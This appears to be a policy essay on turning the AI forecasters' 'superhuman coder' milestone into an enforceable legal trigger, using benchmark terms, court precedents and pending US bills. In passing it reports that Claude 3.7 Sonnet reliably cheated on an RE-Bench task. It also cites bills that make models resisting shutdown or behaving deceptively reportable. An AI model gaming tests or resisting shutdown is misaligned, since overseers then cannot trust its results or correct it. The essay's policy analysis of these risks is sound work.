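# Turning the superhuman coder milestone into a legal test

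## What is a superhuman coder, and why might a law refer to one?

A superhuman coder is a hypothetical AI system that does the programming work of AI research as well as the best engineer at a leading AI company, but much faster and more cheaply. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) defined the term that April in *Timelines Forecast*, together with the forecasting firm FutureSearch, while estimating dates for AI 2027, a scenario in which AI systems take over more and more of the work of building their successors. The forecasters expected AI progress to speed up substantially once a superhuman coder existed.

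Members of Congress have since introduced bills that touch on AI systems doing AI research, and the milestone looks like a natural candidate for a trigger, which is a condition in a law that, once met, starts a duty or a power. For example, American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000. No known law uses the superhuman coder as a trigger, and whether one could depends first on what the forecasters meant by the term.

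### The definition, part by part

Under the full definition, roughly, an AI system is a superhuman coder if the company could use 5% of its compute budget (its supply of computing power) to run 30 times as many agents as it has human research engineers. Each agent must, on average, finish the coding tasks of AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer, and the agents must be able to handle tasks in any of its researchers' specialties. The tasks include implementing experiments but exclude coming up with research ideas and choosing among them ("ideation/prioritization"). Speed is measured by time to completion, so a job that takes the best engineer 30 hours takes an agent one hour, however fast the system writes or "thinks".

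| Part of the definition | What kind of thing it is | What an outsider would need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Does the coding tasks of AI research, in every specialty | Capability | Which tasks count, and whether the system finishes them |
| Works 30 times as fast as the best engineer | Capability, set against a fact about the company | How long the system takes, and how long that engineer takes |
| 30 agents for each research engineer | Cost, set against a fact about the company | What one agent costs to run, and how many engineers the company employs |
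| Fits within 5% of the compute budget | Cost, set against a fact about the company | How much compute the company has |
| Leaves out choosing what to research | Limit on the capability | Where implementing an idea ends and having one begins |

Very little of this definition describes the AI system alone. Suppose two companies use the same model, have equally good best engineers and own the same number of chips, and that 5% of those chips can run 10,000 agents at the required speed. A company with 300 research engineers needs 9,000 agents, so it has a superhuman coder, while a company with 500 needs 15,000 and does not. The larger company could meet the definition by buying 50% more chips or laying off 170 engineers, without changing the model. This hardly matters for forecasting, because a factor of two in headcount is small compared with the uncertainty about dates, but it would matter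 a good deal to a company whose legal duties depended on the answer.

The summary and the formal definition also differ. In their summary, Lifland and Jurkovic describe a system that can do "any coding tasks" the best engineer does, while the formal definition sets the speed requirement as an average. A system that did most tasks very quickly but failed at a few might meet the average, but it would not fit the summary's description.

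The definition excludes research ideas, but coding work still involves some of what people call research judgment. Dan Schwarz, of FutureSearch, accepts that the definition leaves research priorities to humans, but points out that even a narrow instruction, such as speeding up one piece of code, leaves the coder to decide which approach to try, how to split the work across a team of agents, and how to combine the results. Lifland and Jurkovic guessed that the first superhuman coder would have at least the research judgment of a median researcher at a leading company, but they did not require it.

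### The move to the automated coder

By the end of 2025 the same forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, had a new headline milestone, the automated coder. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines an automated coder as a system that can replace the entire coding staff of a company's AI project. Under the working definition, if all the human coders were removed and the AI were given 5% of the project's compute, the project should go as fast as it would with human coders and no AI. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026) describes the milestone more bluntly, as the point when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

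The group explains the change in a brief footnote, writing that the automated coder has "a weaker efficiency requirement". The new definition drops the two multipliers of 30. The structure of the model probably explains the rest. Its first stage ends when a company no longer needs human coders, whether or not the AI that replaces them is also 30 times as fast. The group later describes the superhuman coder as a similar but somewhat stronger milestone.

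The newer version is short, which makes it attractive to a drafter, but it replaces awkward arithmetic with a hypothetical choice. No company will dismiss its engineers to find out whether it has passed the threshold. The baseline in the December version is a company that codes entirely without AI, and such a company would be hard to find for a comparison.

### Why a government might want a coding trigger

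Models of AI research automation usually divide the work into software engineering and "research taste", the skill of deciding which experiments are worth running. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a report from the think tank Institute for Progress, uses this division and finds clearer evidence of fast improvement in engineering. One reason is that code is comparatively easy to grade, since a tester can check whether a program runs or whether a training script has become faster. A legislature that wanted to act on AI research automation as a whole could reasonably start with software engineering because it can measure progress there.

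The other attraction of the milestone is warning time. Fist and colleagues write that automated AI research could produce dangerous capabilities before there are defenses against them, and could reduce human oversight of how companies build new systems. If automated coding comes before both of these dangers, a law keyed to coding could put reporting or testing in place early. How early is very uncertain. In December 2025 Lifland gave a 30% chance that the step from an automated coder to superintelligence (AI far beyond the best humans at nearly every mental task) would take less than a year, and a 60% chance that it would take less than three.

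The warning could also be false. In the AI Futures Project's own model, better coding matters less and less once a company runs short of compute for its experiments. Fist and colleagues add that full automation might only sustain the current rate of progress. They found mixed evidence of acceleration so far. Anthropic's benchmarking suggested that its newest models had started a steeper trend, but independent measurements by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent speedup as of August 2026. A coding trigger would therefore detect a change in how companies do research, but lawmakers would still be assuming that the change brings danger.

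That bet got more attention on July 28, 2026, when employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signers included senior executives, and by August the count had passed 1,300. The blogger Zvi reprinted the text, along with endorsements from OpenAI and Anthropic, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. The signers say that AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that no company or country wants to slow down alone. They ask the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They do not ask for a slowdown now or specify what level of automation should trigger one.

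Fist and colleagues call the word "pacing" vague and try to give it a conditional form. The government would specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. A company that crossed a threshold would face incentives to move computing power and staff toward safety research or toward spreading existing AI more widely. They argue that concrete thresholds might let opposing camps compromise, because part of the disagreement over pacing is about what AI will be able to do. Someone who thinks AI will never replace a company's programmers and someone who expects it by 2028 will not agree to slow down today, but they might agree to a rule that applies only if the replacement happens, since the skeptic expects the rule never to take effect.

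The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, from the same month, makes a similar point about a different rule, which would let companies use only models at least nine months old for AI research. People who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself may accept such a rule because they expect it to change little. The document also comes close to using the milestone as a trigger. To estimate the effect of limits on companies' use of compute, the forecasters assumed that the limits would begin when companies reached the automated coder milestone, but they did not draft a legal test for it.

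The compromise argument is a good one, but it works only if both sides trust the threshold. Skeptics have no reason to agree to a test that they suspect would be triggered too early, by a benchmark score with little connection to real work. And if the two sides agree on a phrase but interpret it differently, they have only postponed their disagreement.

There is also a reason to put the threshold in law instead of leaving it to companies. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* says that no single lab should decide the pace of AI development, and that governments need institutions able to evaluate frontier systems and track how their capabilities change. Someone outside the company would then have to know when a system had crossed the threshold. So far, people have defined that threshold loosely. For example, *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) recommends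 four safeguards for when AI agents "significantly automate or accelerate AI development", so whether the safeguards apply depends on what counts as "significantly".

### Where coding automation stands

AI now writes much of the code at leading AI companies, while engineers direct and check it. Fortune (2026) reported in February that Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, had not edited a line by hand since November but still reviewed the code. Estimates of the speedup vary widely. Redwood Research's *My picture of the present in AI* put it at about 1.4 times for research engineering at the start of 2026. In August the AI Futures Project cited both a study by METR, an organization that measures AI capabilities, and an internal Anthropic survey from April. The study found a speedup of between 1.04 and 1.2 times, which METR thought was too low, while the survey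 averaged 4 times. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, estimated that the speedup is 2 times now, that it would be 20 times with an automated coder, and that the gain over unaided work doubles every five months. Those estimates put the milestone about 21 months away, in spring 2028. Lifland's April median was mid-2030, and the group's August forecasts were only slightly earlier than its April ones. According to an analysis that Willison (2026) excerpted in June, the parts of the work that still resist automation are deciding what to build, verifying and answering for the result, and the deep understanding that both require.

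### The vocabulary of measurement

Speedup estimates are based partly on engineers' reports about their own work. A law would more likely rely on tests. Four terms come up in nearly every discussion of such tests.

A task suite is a fixed collection of tasks with a method for grading each one. RE-Bench, for example, contains seven AI research tasks, such as making a piece of model-training code run faster. Lifland and Jurkovic used only five. They dropped one because a model could too easily succeed by luck, and another because Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model they were examining, reliably cheated on it. These decisions are sensible, and they show that somebody has to decide which tasks stay in the suite.

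The pass rate is the share of attempted tasks that a system completes to the required quality. The definition of a superhuman coder does not include a pass rate, although the forecasters used 80% in their intermediate coding milestones.

A time horizon is the difficulty of the tasks a system can complete at a given pass rate, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled person rather than how long the AI works. If a system completes 80% of the tasks that take a skilled person one hour, its 80% time horizon is one hour. In early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% time horizon was 15 minutes.

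The harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and perhaps repeated attempts. The same model can score differently with a harness that only lets it run commands than with one that has it try a task ten times and submit the best result. A reader of the AI Futures Project's December post objected that METR's basic harness might understate what models can do with better tooling. One of the forecasters replied that METR had since compared several harnesses and was more confident in its results, but agreed the concern was valid.

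### A forecast and a legal test

None of these terms specifies what score a superhuman coder would have. Lifland and Jurkovic used the same definition and the same METR data but disagreed about the 80% time horizon a system would need. Lifland's central estimate was 10 years of human work, with an 80% range from one month to 1,200 years, while Jurkovic's central estimate was a month and a half. A year later, Kokotajlo lowered his requirement for the automated coder from three years to one because a new Anthropic model, Opus 4.6, had impressed him. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project wrote that it was unclear whether any finite time horizon corresponds to the milestone.

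There is nothing wrong with this in a forecast. Lifland and Jurkovic included a disclaimer that theirs "relies substantially on intuitive judgment", and they published the code so that anyone who disagreed could enter other numbers and get another date. FutureSearch disagreed, and the forecasters didn't have to settle on one date. Its median was 2033, compared with 2028 for Jurkovic and 2030 for Lifland.

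A legal test has to produce one answer that binds even a company that thinks it is wrong. If crossing the line means halting a training run worth a great deal of money, the company will argue that its agents fail at some tasks, that the testers picked the wrong engineer for comparison, or that 5% of its compute is less than the government supposes. An official's impression of the model will not settle these arguments. Even much plainer terms can stay unsettled for years. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) gives the example of a 2022 US law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, which still had no settled definition of a reportable incident four years after Congress passed it.

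## What must a test be like for an agency to apply it and a court to uphold it?

A legal test is administrable if an agency can apply it consistently, a developer can predict the result, and a court can check the agency's work. In the United States, the requirements for such a test come from the Constitution, the statute that creates the test, and the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make and defend their decisions. The requirements also depend on whether Congress or an agency writes the test. If Congress puts "as good as the best engineer" into a statute, a company can argue about what the phrase means, but it can have the phrase struck down only by showing that it is unconstitutional. If an agency puts the phrase into a regulation, the company can also argue that the agency lacked authority or reasoned badly.

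### Rules and standards

Lawyers distinguish between rules and standards. A rule sets in advance what is allowed, like a speed limit of 65 miles per hour. A standard leaves someone to judge that case by case, like a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed. "As good as the best engineer" is a standard, even though it sounds like a measurement, because nobody has decided which engineer, which work, or how close counts as equal.

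*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares the costs of the two. A rule takes more work to write, because someone has to settle its content before anyone acts. A standard takes less work to write but more to use, since everyone who wants to obey it has to guess what a court will decide, and the court has to work out the answer for each case. Rules therefore tend to be the better choice when the same question comes up often. They also influence behavior more, because people can easily find out what a rule requires before they act.

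A coding trigger seems to me to justify the work of writing a precise rule in advance, rather than leaving courts to interpret a standard later. Only a handful of companies are anywhere near the milestone, and each would cross it once, which favors a standard. But each company would have to check whether it had crossed with every new model, and the trigger is meant to change what the company does next. If a court decided in 2031 what "best engineer" meant in 2028, the warning time that made coding attractive as a trigger would be gone.

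Congress could enact the loose phrase and direct an agency to publish a precise test before any duties begin. On Kaplow's analysis, whether the rule's content is set before companies act matters more than which body sets it.

Any fixed line will look somewhat arbitrary. Weil, Arnold and colleagues (2025) point out in *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report*, a response to a California working group on AI policy, that nothing special happens between 65 and 66 miles per hour, yet governments still set speed limits. A harder problem is that a test can contain exact numbers and still not be a rule. The forecasters' definition of a superhuman coder has two multipliers of 30 and a 5% compute budget, but it compares the AI with an unspecified engineer. A car-safety regulation with much the same defect reached a federal appeals court in 1972.

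### The crash-test dummy

The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966 required federal car-safety standards to be practicable, to meet the need for safety, and to be "stated in objective terms". Under this law, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration issued Standard 208, which gave manufacturers until August 1975 to protect everyone in a car without relying on them to fasten a belt. In practice, this meant installing airbags.

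To show that a car complied with the standard, a manufacturer had to run several tests, including a crash into a fixed barrier at 30 miles per hour with instrumented dummies inside. The standard set exact limits for each dummy: its chest could not decelerate at more than 60 g except in very brief peaks, its upper leg could not bear more than 1,400 pounds, and its head could not score above 1,000 on a severity index. Chrysler, Ford and other manufacturers challenged the standard and won because of the dummy.

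In *Chrysler Corporation v. Department of Transportation*, Judge Peck (1972) held for the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, that a test is objective if it gives identical results when someone exactly duplicates the conditions, if a rational procedure can decisively show whether a product complies, and if the answer comes from measuring instruments rather than people's opinions. Peck took this definition from earlier comments by the Center for Auto Safety, an advocacy group that was asking the court to uphold the disputed standard.

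The dummy did not meet the definition. Its specification allowed anything from a very stiff neck to a very flexible one, and the neck affected the forces on the head. Two dummies could satisfy the specification and have chests that reacted very differently. The head had to be shaped like a human head and have a pliable covering, but the specification did not set the covering's thickness. The same car could therefore pass with one approved dummy and fail with another.

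A subcommittee of the engineering society that published the specification had already noted that the specification described a research tool in general terms and could serve only as a guide. The agency admitted that the specification was incomplete but called it the best available and promised a better one later. It also promised not to hold a failed government test against a manufacturer if the manufacturer's own tests were sound and the dummies caused the difference in results. Peck called the second promise "illusory", because the agency would have to make as many as three subjective judgments to apply it. Manufacturers faced fines of up to $1,000 per vehicle, capped at $400,000, and they needed to know that their results would match the government's.

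The manufacturers lost most of their other arguments. The court agreed that the agency could require technology that did not yet exist, but held that it could not require companies to invent both a safety device and the instrument for testing it. The court ordered the agency to write specifications that would "assure comparable results among testing agencies", and to give manufacturers a reasonable time afterward to comply.

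In a coding test, the AI system corresponds to the car and the required pass rate to the 60 g limit. The tasks, the reference codebase (the software the AI works in), the harness and the human engineer together correspond to the dummy, because the tester uses them to take the reading. The engineer is probably the least well defined of these. Someone who wrote the codebase will often fix a bug in it much faster than an equally talented newcomer. The tester also has to decide which AI tools, if any, the engineer may use. Two honest testers could therefore apply the standard "as good as the best engineer" to the same system and reach opposite conclusions.

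Today's coding tests are also research tools. If an agency dropped tasks after seeing a company's score, as the forecasters dropped two from RE-Bench, it would be making the kind of judgment that Peck rejected.

In its final order, the court asked only for comparable results. The demand for identical results, taken literally, would rule out nearly any test of a modern AI system, because these systems usually choose their output partly at random and may solve a task on one run and fail it on the next. A tester can get comparable results by running each task many times and reporting an average with a margin of error. An agency could then require a score to exceed the threshold by more than that margin.

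The preference for instruments over opinions is easier to satisfy for some coding tasks than others. A computer can check whether a program runs and how fast, but a reviewer usually has to judge whether other engineers could maintain the code. Peck wrote in a footnote that simple visual observation is also objective when there is no room for disagreement about what happened. An agency that wanted to use human graders would therefore need evidence that they agree with one another.

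Judge Miller dissented on this part of the case. He thought "objective" meant only "measurable", and that the requirement covered the injury limits but not the dummy. In his view, the agency could use the best dummy available, improve it as the technology advanced, and tell companies the final details a reasonable time before the deadline. He warned that the majority was indefinitely postponing a device that could save lives. Someone who expects automated AI research within a few years might make the same objection to waiting for a better coding test.

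I think Miller's worry is reasonable, but the majority asked for less than he suggested. It wanted a fixed dummy, and the agency had said it could legally freeze the design with blueprints. An AI agency could also freeze a set of tasks, a codebase and a harness long before researchers agreed on the ideal ones. The court declined to decide whether the dummy poorly predicted what happens to people, and a fixed coding test could also be a bad one, giving the same answer every time while revealing little about whether a company still needs its engineers.

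A few months later, Peck (1973), in *Ford Motor Company v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration*, considered the remaining requirements. The injury limits were invalid along with the dummy, but the court kept a requirement for seat belts that prevented the engine from starting until front-seat occupants had buckled up. It could keep this requirement because an older, very detailed standard for testing belts filled the gap. A coding law could include a similar fallback, so that companies would still have duties if a court struck down one test.

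The word "objective" came from the car-safety statute, and Congress could leave it out of an AI law. A company challenging the test would then have to rely on more general arguments.

### Vagueness and fair notice

Under the Constitution's guarantee of due process, the government cannot punish people under a law so vague that they cannot tell what it forbids or that officials can enforce it however they like. How much vagueness courts will accept depends on the kind of law. In Hoffman Estates v. Flipside (1982), the Supreme Court rejected a shop's challenge to a village ordinance that required a license to sell items "designed or marketed for use" with illegal drugs. The shop had sued before anyone enforced the ordinance.

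The Court explained that it tolerates more vagueness in economic regulation, because businesses can plan ahead, read the law and ask officials what it means. It also tolerates more when the penalties are civil rather than criminal, and a requirement that the violator acted knowingly can reduce the uncertainty. The Court is stricter when a law threatens free speech.

Most of these factors favor a coding trigger. Leading AI companies have plenty of lawyers and regular contact with the government, so a civil duty to report a system "as good as the best engineer" would probably survive a challenge to the phrase as a whole. The exception is speech, since *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that the First Amendment protects academic AI research and probably commercial research. The paper also concludes that the amendment likely protects model algorithms but not model weights, the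 numbers a model learns in training, and it describes the status of software as unsettled. If the paper is right, a trigger that stopped a company from publishing research would need clearer wording than one that required it to file a report.

Courts demand more precision from a law that carries criminal penalties. Johnson v. United States (2015) concerned a federal law that raised the sentence for a felon caught with a gun from a maximum of 10 years to a minimum of 15 if he had three earlier convictions for violent felonies or serious drug crimes. One clause counted as a violent felony any crime that "presents a serious potential risk of physical injury". Earlier decisions required judges to imagine the ordinary case of a crime, instead of looking at what the defendant had done, and then decide whether its risk was serious enough. The Supreme Court struck the clause down because judges had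 no reliable way to identify the ordinary case or to decide how much risk was enough. It added that it did not doubt the constitutionality of laws that apply words such as "substantial risk" to real conduct.

The forecasters' newer milestone, the automated coder, would also require a judge to imagine and compare two versions of a company that do not exist. Under "as good as the best engineer", if nobody runs a test, the judge would have to imagine the engineer and then decide how close is close enough. Naming the tasks and having a real engineer do them would let the judge rely on facts. Johnson was about prison sentences, and courts would not apply it as strictly to a civil fine, but it is a serious warning to anyone who wants to enforce a pause on AI development with criminal penalties.

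A regulation can be clear enough to be valid and still too unclear to support a fine. The leading example is the D.C. Circuit's *General Electric Company v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (1995). According to the Environmental Law Reporter's summary, *General Elec. Co. v. EPA* (1995), the company used solvent to rinse transformers contaminated with PCBs, a group of toxic chemicals, then distilled and recycled the solvent before incinerating it. EPA thought its regulations required immediate incineration and fined the company $25,000. Judge Tatel accepted EPA's reading as permissible but set aside the fine because the regulations had not given the company fair warning of that reading. The court asked whether a company acting in good faith could have identified the agency's requirements with "ascertainable certainty" from its rules and public statements.

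ELR's *Rollins Envtl. Servs. (NJ) v. EPA* describes a similar case in which EPA imposed a $25,000 penalty on the ground that its regulation was clear, although the evidence showed that EPA itself had been unsure what the regulation meant. The court held the penalty improper. Mintz (2016) writes in *Development of New EPA Regulations in an Era of Scarcity* that ambiguity can also prevent enforcement altogether or weaken an agency's position in settlement negotiations.

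Suppose a company assumes that "the best engineer" means an engineer working with the latest AI tools, and decides that its new system is not yet as good. The agency later announces that it meant an engineer working unaided, a standard the system met six months earlier. A court might accept the agency's reading for the future and still cancel the fine for those six months. The government can tolerate that result when it regulates a solvent, but six months might be most of the warning that a superhuman coder trigger was meant to provide.

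One way around this is to start the duty when the agency issues a written finding of the crossing, rather than at the crossing itself. The company could not then claim that it did not know. But the agency would have to notice the crossing first, and it would normally have to let the company respond before ordering anything as costly as a pause. Mark and Scher consider due-process problems negligible for schemes in which companies need the government's approval, but they advise regulators to define exactly what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins.

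### What the court leaves to the agency

Courts also review an agency's reasoning. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, they set aside decisions that are "arbitrary" or "capricious", and Standard 208 is again the classic example. In 1981 the agency abandoned the requirement for automatic protection, and in 1983 the Supreme Court held in Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm that the agency had not justified the change and had not even considered requiring airbags alone. An agency has to examine the relevant evidence and explain how it led to the agency's choice. For a coding test, the agency would have to explain why the chosen tasks represent the coding work of AI research, why the pass rate is 80% and not 60%, and why reaching that rate should trigger the duty.

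The agency must support its explanation with evidence that a court can examine. In the Chrysler case, the agency argued that the court should check little more than whether it had followed the proper procedure, and that it could rely on material in its own files without showing it to the companies. Peck rejected both arguments, given what the car-safety law required. This could be a problem for AI testing, because testers often keep their tasks secret so that developers can't train on them. An agency could probably publish the specification and some sample tasks and keep the live ones sealed, as examination boards do, but it would have to be ready to show the sealed tasks to a judge.

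Courts give considerable deference to an agency's technical judgments once the agency has explained them. In Baltimore Gas v. NRDC (1983), the Supreme Court reviewed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's assumption, used in licensing power plants, that permanently stored nuclear waste would release nothing harmful into the environment. No permanent repository existed yet, but the Court upheld the assumption without dissent because the Commission had disclosed the uncertainties and was making predictions at the frontiers of science, where judges should be most deferential. An agency's finding that a given score predicts real performance would have a good claim to the same deference, and would be safest if the agency disclosed how much experts disagree about the score.

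Judges now decide for themselves what a statute means, though they may consider the agency's views. For forty years, under the Chevron doctrine, courts generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law, but the Supreme Court ended that practice in Loper Bright v. Raimondo (2024). If Congress wrote only "as good as the best engineer," a judge would decide whether that means the best engineer at the company or the best anywhere, and whether being "as good" includes being as fast. The judge would defer to the agency only on whether a particular system had met the test as the judge understood it.

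The Supreme Court said in *Loper Bright* that Congress may still give an agency the job of defining a term, so *Defining Technologies of our Time* (Adams, Bogen and colleagues, 2026), a handbook on AI definitions, goes too far when it claims that Congress can no longer leave such definitions to agencies. One of the Court's examples was a law that requires nuclear companies to report any defect that could create a "substantial safety hazard", as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission defines it by regulation. A coding trigger would need a very similar law, with a loose phrase, a duty to report, and a clear instruction to an agency to supply the details. A court would still check that the agency stayed within its instructions and reasoned properly.

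Mark and Scher argue that the instruction has to come from new legislation, because under the major questions doctrine courts expect Congress to clearly authorize an agency to decide questions of great economic and political significance. They also worry that rulemaking is too slow for AI. An agency usually has to publish a proposal, invite comments and answer them, so a test detailed enough to satisfy a judge like Peck might be out of date before it took effect.

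Weil and colleagues call updating perhaps the most important element of an AI policy. They note that the final draft of SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, included no updating except an adjustment for inflation. They recommend reviews at predictable intervals and a clause stating the law's purpose, so that an agency can revise a threshold without surprising companies or stretching the law beyond what legislators intended. For a coding test, the agency might replace the tasks every year using a published method that stays the same.

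Courts would review a state law somewhat differently. The constitutional limits on vagueness apply to the states too, but the Administrative Procedure Act and Loper Bright concern federal agencies, and each state has its own rules about how much judges defer to agencies.

### The law already uses vague terms

A legal test may not need this much precision. Drivers and doctors must take "reasonable care", which has no numerical definition. In Nash v. United States (1913), the Supreme Court upheld criminal penalties under the broad Sherman Antitrust Act, and Justice Holmes wrote that the law is full of cases in which a man's fate depends on his estimating some matter of degree correctly. In patent law, an inventor cannot patent something that would have been obvious to a "person having ordinary skill in the art", and courts regularly decide what this imaginary person would have known. Perhaps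 they could do the same for the best engineer.

A vague law can still be workable, especially when a careful person can easily stay on the safe side of it. A driver who is unsure what speed is reasonable can slow down, and a company that is unsure whether it has to file a report can file one. A company that is unsure whether it has to stop a training run has no such easy option, because stopping a year too early could lose it billions of dollars and its lead over competitors.

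Courts have also given terms like "reasonable care" meaning through a great many cases. There are no cases about whether an AI system matches the best engineer at a company, and there may never be many, since each company would reach that milestone only once. Courts also usually apply these terms to the past. Lawyers in a patent case can spend years arguing over whether an invention would have been obvious to an ordinary engineer, and the invention doesn't change in that time, but an AI company would keep developing its systems during a dispute.

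So a loose phrase could probably support a duty to notify the government, or help a court assign liability after an accident. For a pause, or for anything with heavy penalties, I think Congress or an agency would have to specify the test in advance. A drafter could put these questions to any proposed wording:

- Does it fix the tasks, the codebase, the harness and the human comparison closely enough that two testers would build the same test?
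- Would those testers get comparable results, and what happens to a score within the margin of error?
- Can a company run the test itself beforehand and expect the government to get the same answer?
- Does the statute clearly tell an agency to define the open terms, and does a public body make the final decision if private firms do the testing?
- Can the agency show, with evidence a judge can examine, that the score has something to do with the danger?
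- Is the wording precise enough for the penalty, especially if the penalty is criminal or the duty restricts speech?
- Can the agency update the test on a predictable schedule, and which duties remain if a court strikes the test down?

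## How do current bills word a trigger for AI that does AI research?

Between June and August 2026, members of Congress wrote three bills that refer directly to AI systems doing AI research. All three use loose wording and require only a report or a disclosure. Bills from later in the year would let the government stop a company from releasing or even developing a model, but they mostly leave an agency to write the trigger. This split roughly matches what courts would tolerate, since a loose phrase can probably support a duty to report but not a pause. A reporting trigger still has to separate companies that have automated their research from those that have not, and the current wording does this poorly.

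### A report within seven days

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a bill by Rep. Nathaniel Moran of Texas, comes closest to a trigger for automated AI research. It requires developers to report certain events to the Secretary of Commerce within seven days. Most of the list concerns things like stolen model weights and models that resist shutdown, but one item is about AI research. A developer has to report under that item if:

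- the Secretary has designated the model as a "covered model";
- there is evidence that the model "has demonstrated the ability" in question;
- the model did so "when unprompted";
- the ability is to "materially accelerate or automate the research, development, evaluation, engineering, or improvement" of advanced AI systems; and
- the developer knows or reasonably believes that this could have serious implications for national security or public safety.

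The Secretary decides only the first of these in advance, by publishing "capability or other thresholds" within 180 days of the law's passage. The developer judges the rest, at least at first. The bill does not name a test, so the evidence could be a benchmark score, an internal memo or something an engineer noticed.

The word "unprompted" causes the most trouble, and the bill does not define it. If a court read it literally, the item would cover only a model that starts doing AI research without being asked, and the trigger would hardly ever go off. It would exclude a superhuman coder that does the work its company gives it, such as speeding up a training program. It would also exclude nearly every test result, because a test begins with instructions. A court could instead read "unprompted" to mean that nobody has to guide the model through each step. Coding agents at the leading companies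 already work that way at least part of the time, so those companies might owe a report on the law's first day.

Moran may have meant something in between. The bill's item on deceptive and evasive models excludes behavior that appears only because testers designed an evaluation to elicit it. "Unprompted" could be shorthand for the same exclusion, in which case the longer wording would be safer.

A second obstacle is that the item depends on what the developer believes. A company whose executives sincerely think that faster AI research is safe and good for the country does not meet this condition, even if they should have believed otherwise, so the most optimistic company would have the least to report. The AI research item is harder to trigger than the bill's items on cyberattacks and on chemical and biological weapons, which cover capabilities that "could" materially help an attacker, whether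 or not someone prompted the model and whatever the developer thinks of the implications.

The seven-day deadline is also hard to apply to gradual progress. It runs from when the developer knows or reasonably believes that reportable activity "has occurred", which works for a theft, but an ability that improves a little with each model has no obvious date. The date matters because the Secretary can fine a company up to $2 million for each day of a continuing violation, so a company that was six months late could owe about $360 million.

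Moran's bill lets the Secretary of Commerce add to the list, by rule, any other capability connected with serious harm. The department could therefore fix some of these problems by writing a clearer item on AI research, without returning to Congress.

No federal or state government may use the information in the report to regulate the developer or bring an enforcement action against it, except to enforce the reporting duty. But agencies may still use the information to "respond to, mitigate, or prevent a risk" to national security or public safety. An order to pause a training run could count as either regulation or a response to such a risk. The bill does not create a power to issue that order, so the government would have to find one in another law, and the company would then argue that the government could not use the report.

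### Defense contractors and the reasonable person

The U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, which Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand introduced on June 2, 2026, would put a similar duty into Department of Defense contracts. Companies that supply the department with frontier models would have to report "materially concerning model behavior" within seven days, and the bill's examples of such behavior include "automated research and development toward increasingly powerful artificial systems". The duty would apply to any model the contractor develops, whether or not the department buys it, so it could cover a coding system that the company uses only internally. This matters because a company would probably use a superhuman coder on its own research before selling it.

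The list is grammatically ambiguous. It opens with "materially increased capability for cyber offense", and "materially increased capability" may or may not apply to the later items. If it applies to automated research, a company must report when its models become much better at that research. If it doesn't, any automated research counts, and the company must report something it does every day. The list ends with a catch-all for other behavior that poses a significant risk, and a company's lawyer would argue that the risk requirement covers every item.

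A contractor does not have to report behavior that it has already disclosed. This prevents repeated reports, but a company that disclosed in 2027 that it uses AI to automate parts of its research might claim that this disclosure still covered its behavior in 2029.

Gillibrand's bill is better than Moran's on who judges whether the trigger has been met. The seven days start when the contractor discovers a behavior named in the department's guidance, or one that "a reasonable person would deem likely to be material", so an executive's sincere optimism would not excuse a failure to report. The Secretary of Defense would have to publish the guidance within 90 days, with examples of reportable incidents and the factors that make an incident material, and update it as AI capabilities change. One example could be a model that completes 80% of a named task suite without human help.

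The bill covers only companies with qualifying contracts, so it can miss a leading developer. For example, the Trump administration banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February 2026, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The bill also sets no fine for a missed report, so the department would have to rely on ordinary contract remedies, such as ending the contract.

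### Measurement without a threshold

Rep. George Whitesides's *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill dated August 20, builds on voluntary agreements under which the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests AI models before their release. The bill would bar NIST's director from signing such an agreement unless the developer promised to disclose, on request, how much it had used AI to build the model. It suggests that developers disclose figures they already keep, an estimate of how far they used AI without human review, and the method behind the estimate. NIST would also have to evaluate whether the model can "autonomously facilitate or conduct" AI research, and to track the trend across the industry.

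"Facilitate" is very broad, since any tool that helps a researcher facilitates research. The breadth does little harm here because the bill sets no threshold at which a duty begins.

The bill measures both what the new model can do and how the company used earlier models to build it. A test for a superhuman coder would need both kinds of information, because most of the forecasters' definition concerns the company rather than the AI. NIST would also need years of such records to justify its choice of pass rate to a court. In that respect, this bill might be more useful for a future trigger than the two reporting bills, even though it has no trigger itself.

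The agreements are voluntary, which is a weakness. A company that objects to the disclosures can decline to sign, and the government then loses both the safety evaluation and the information. Companies could also choose different metrics, which would make it hard to compare them.

### Bills that could stop a company

By December there were three more ambitious proposals: the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy; Sen. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act; and a revised version of the FRONTIER Act from Rep. Lori Trahan. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models and give the government power to block dangerous ones.

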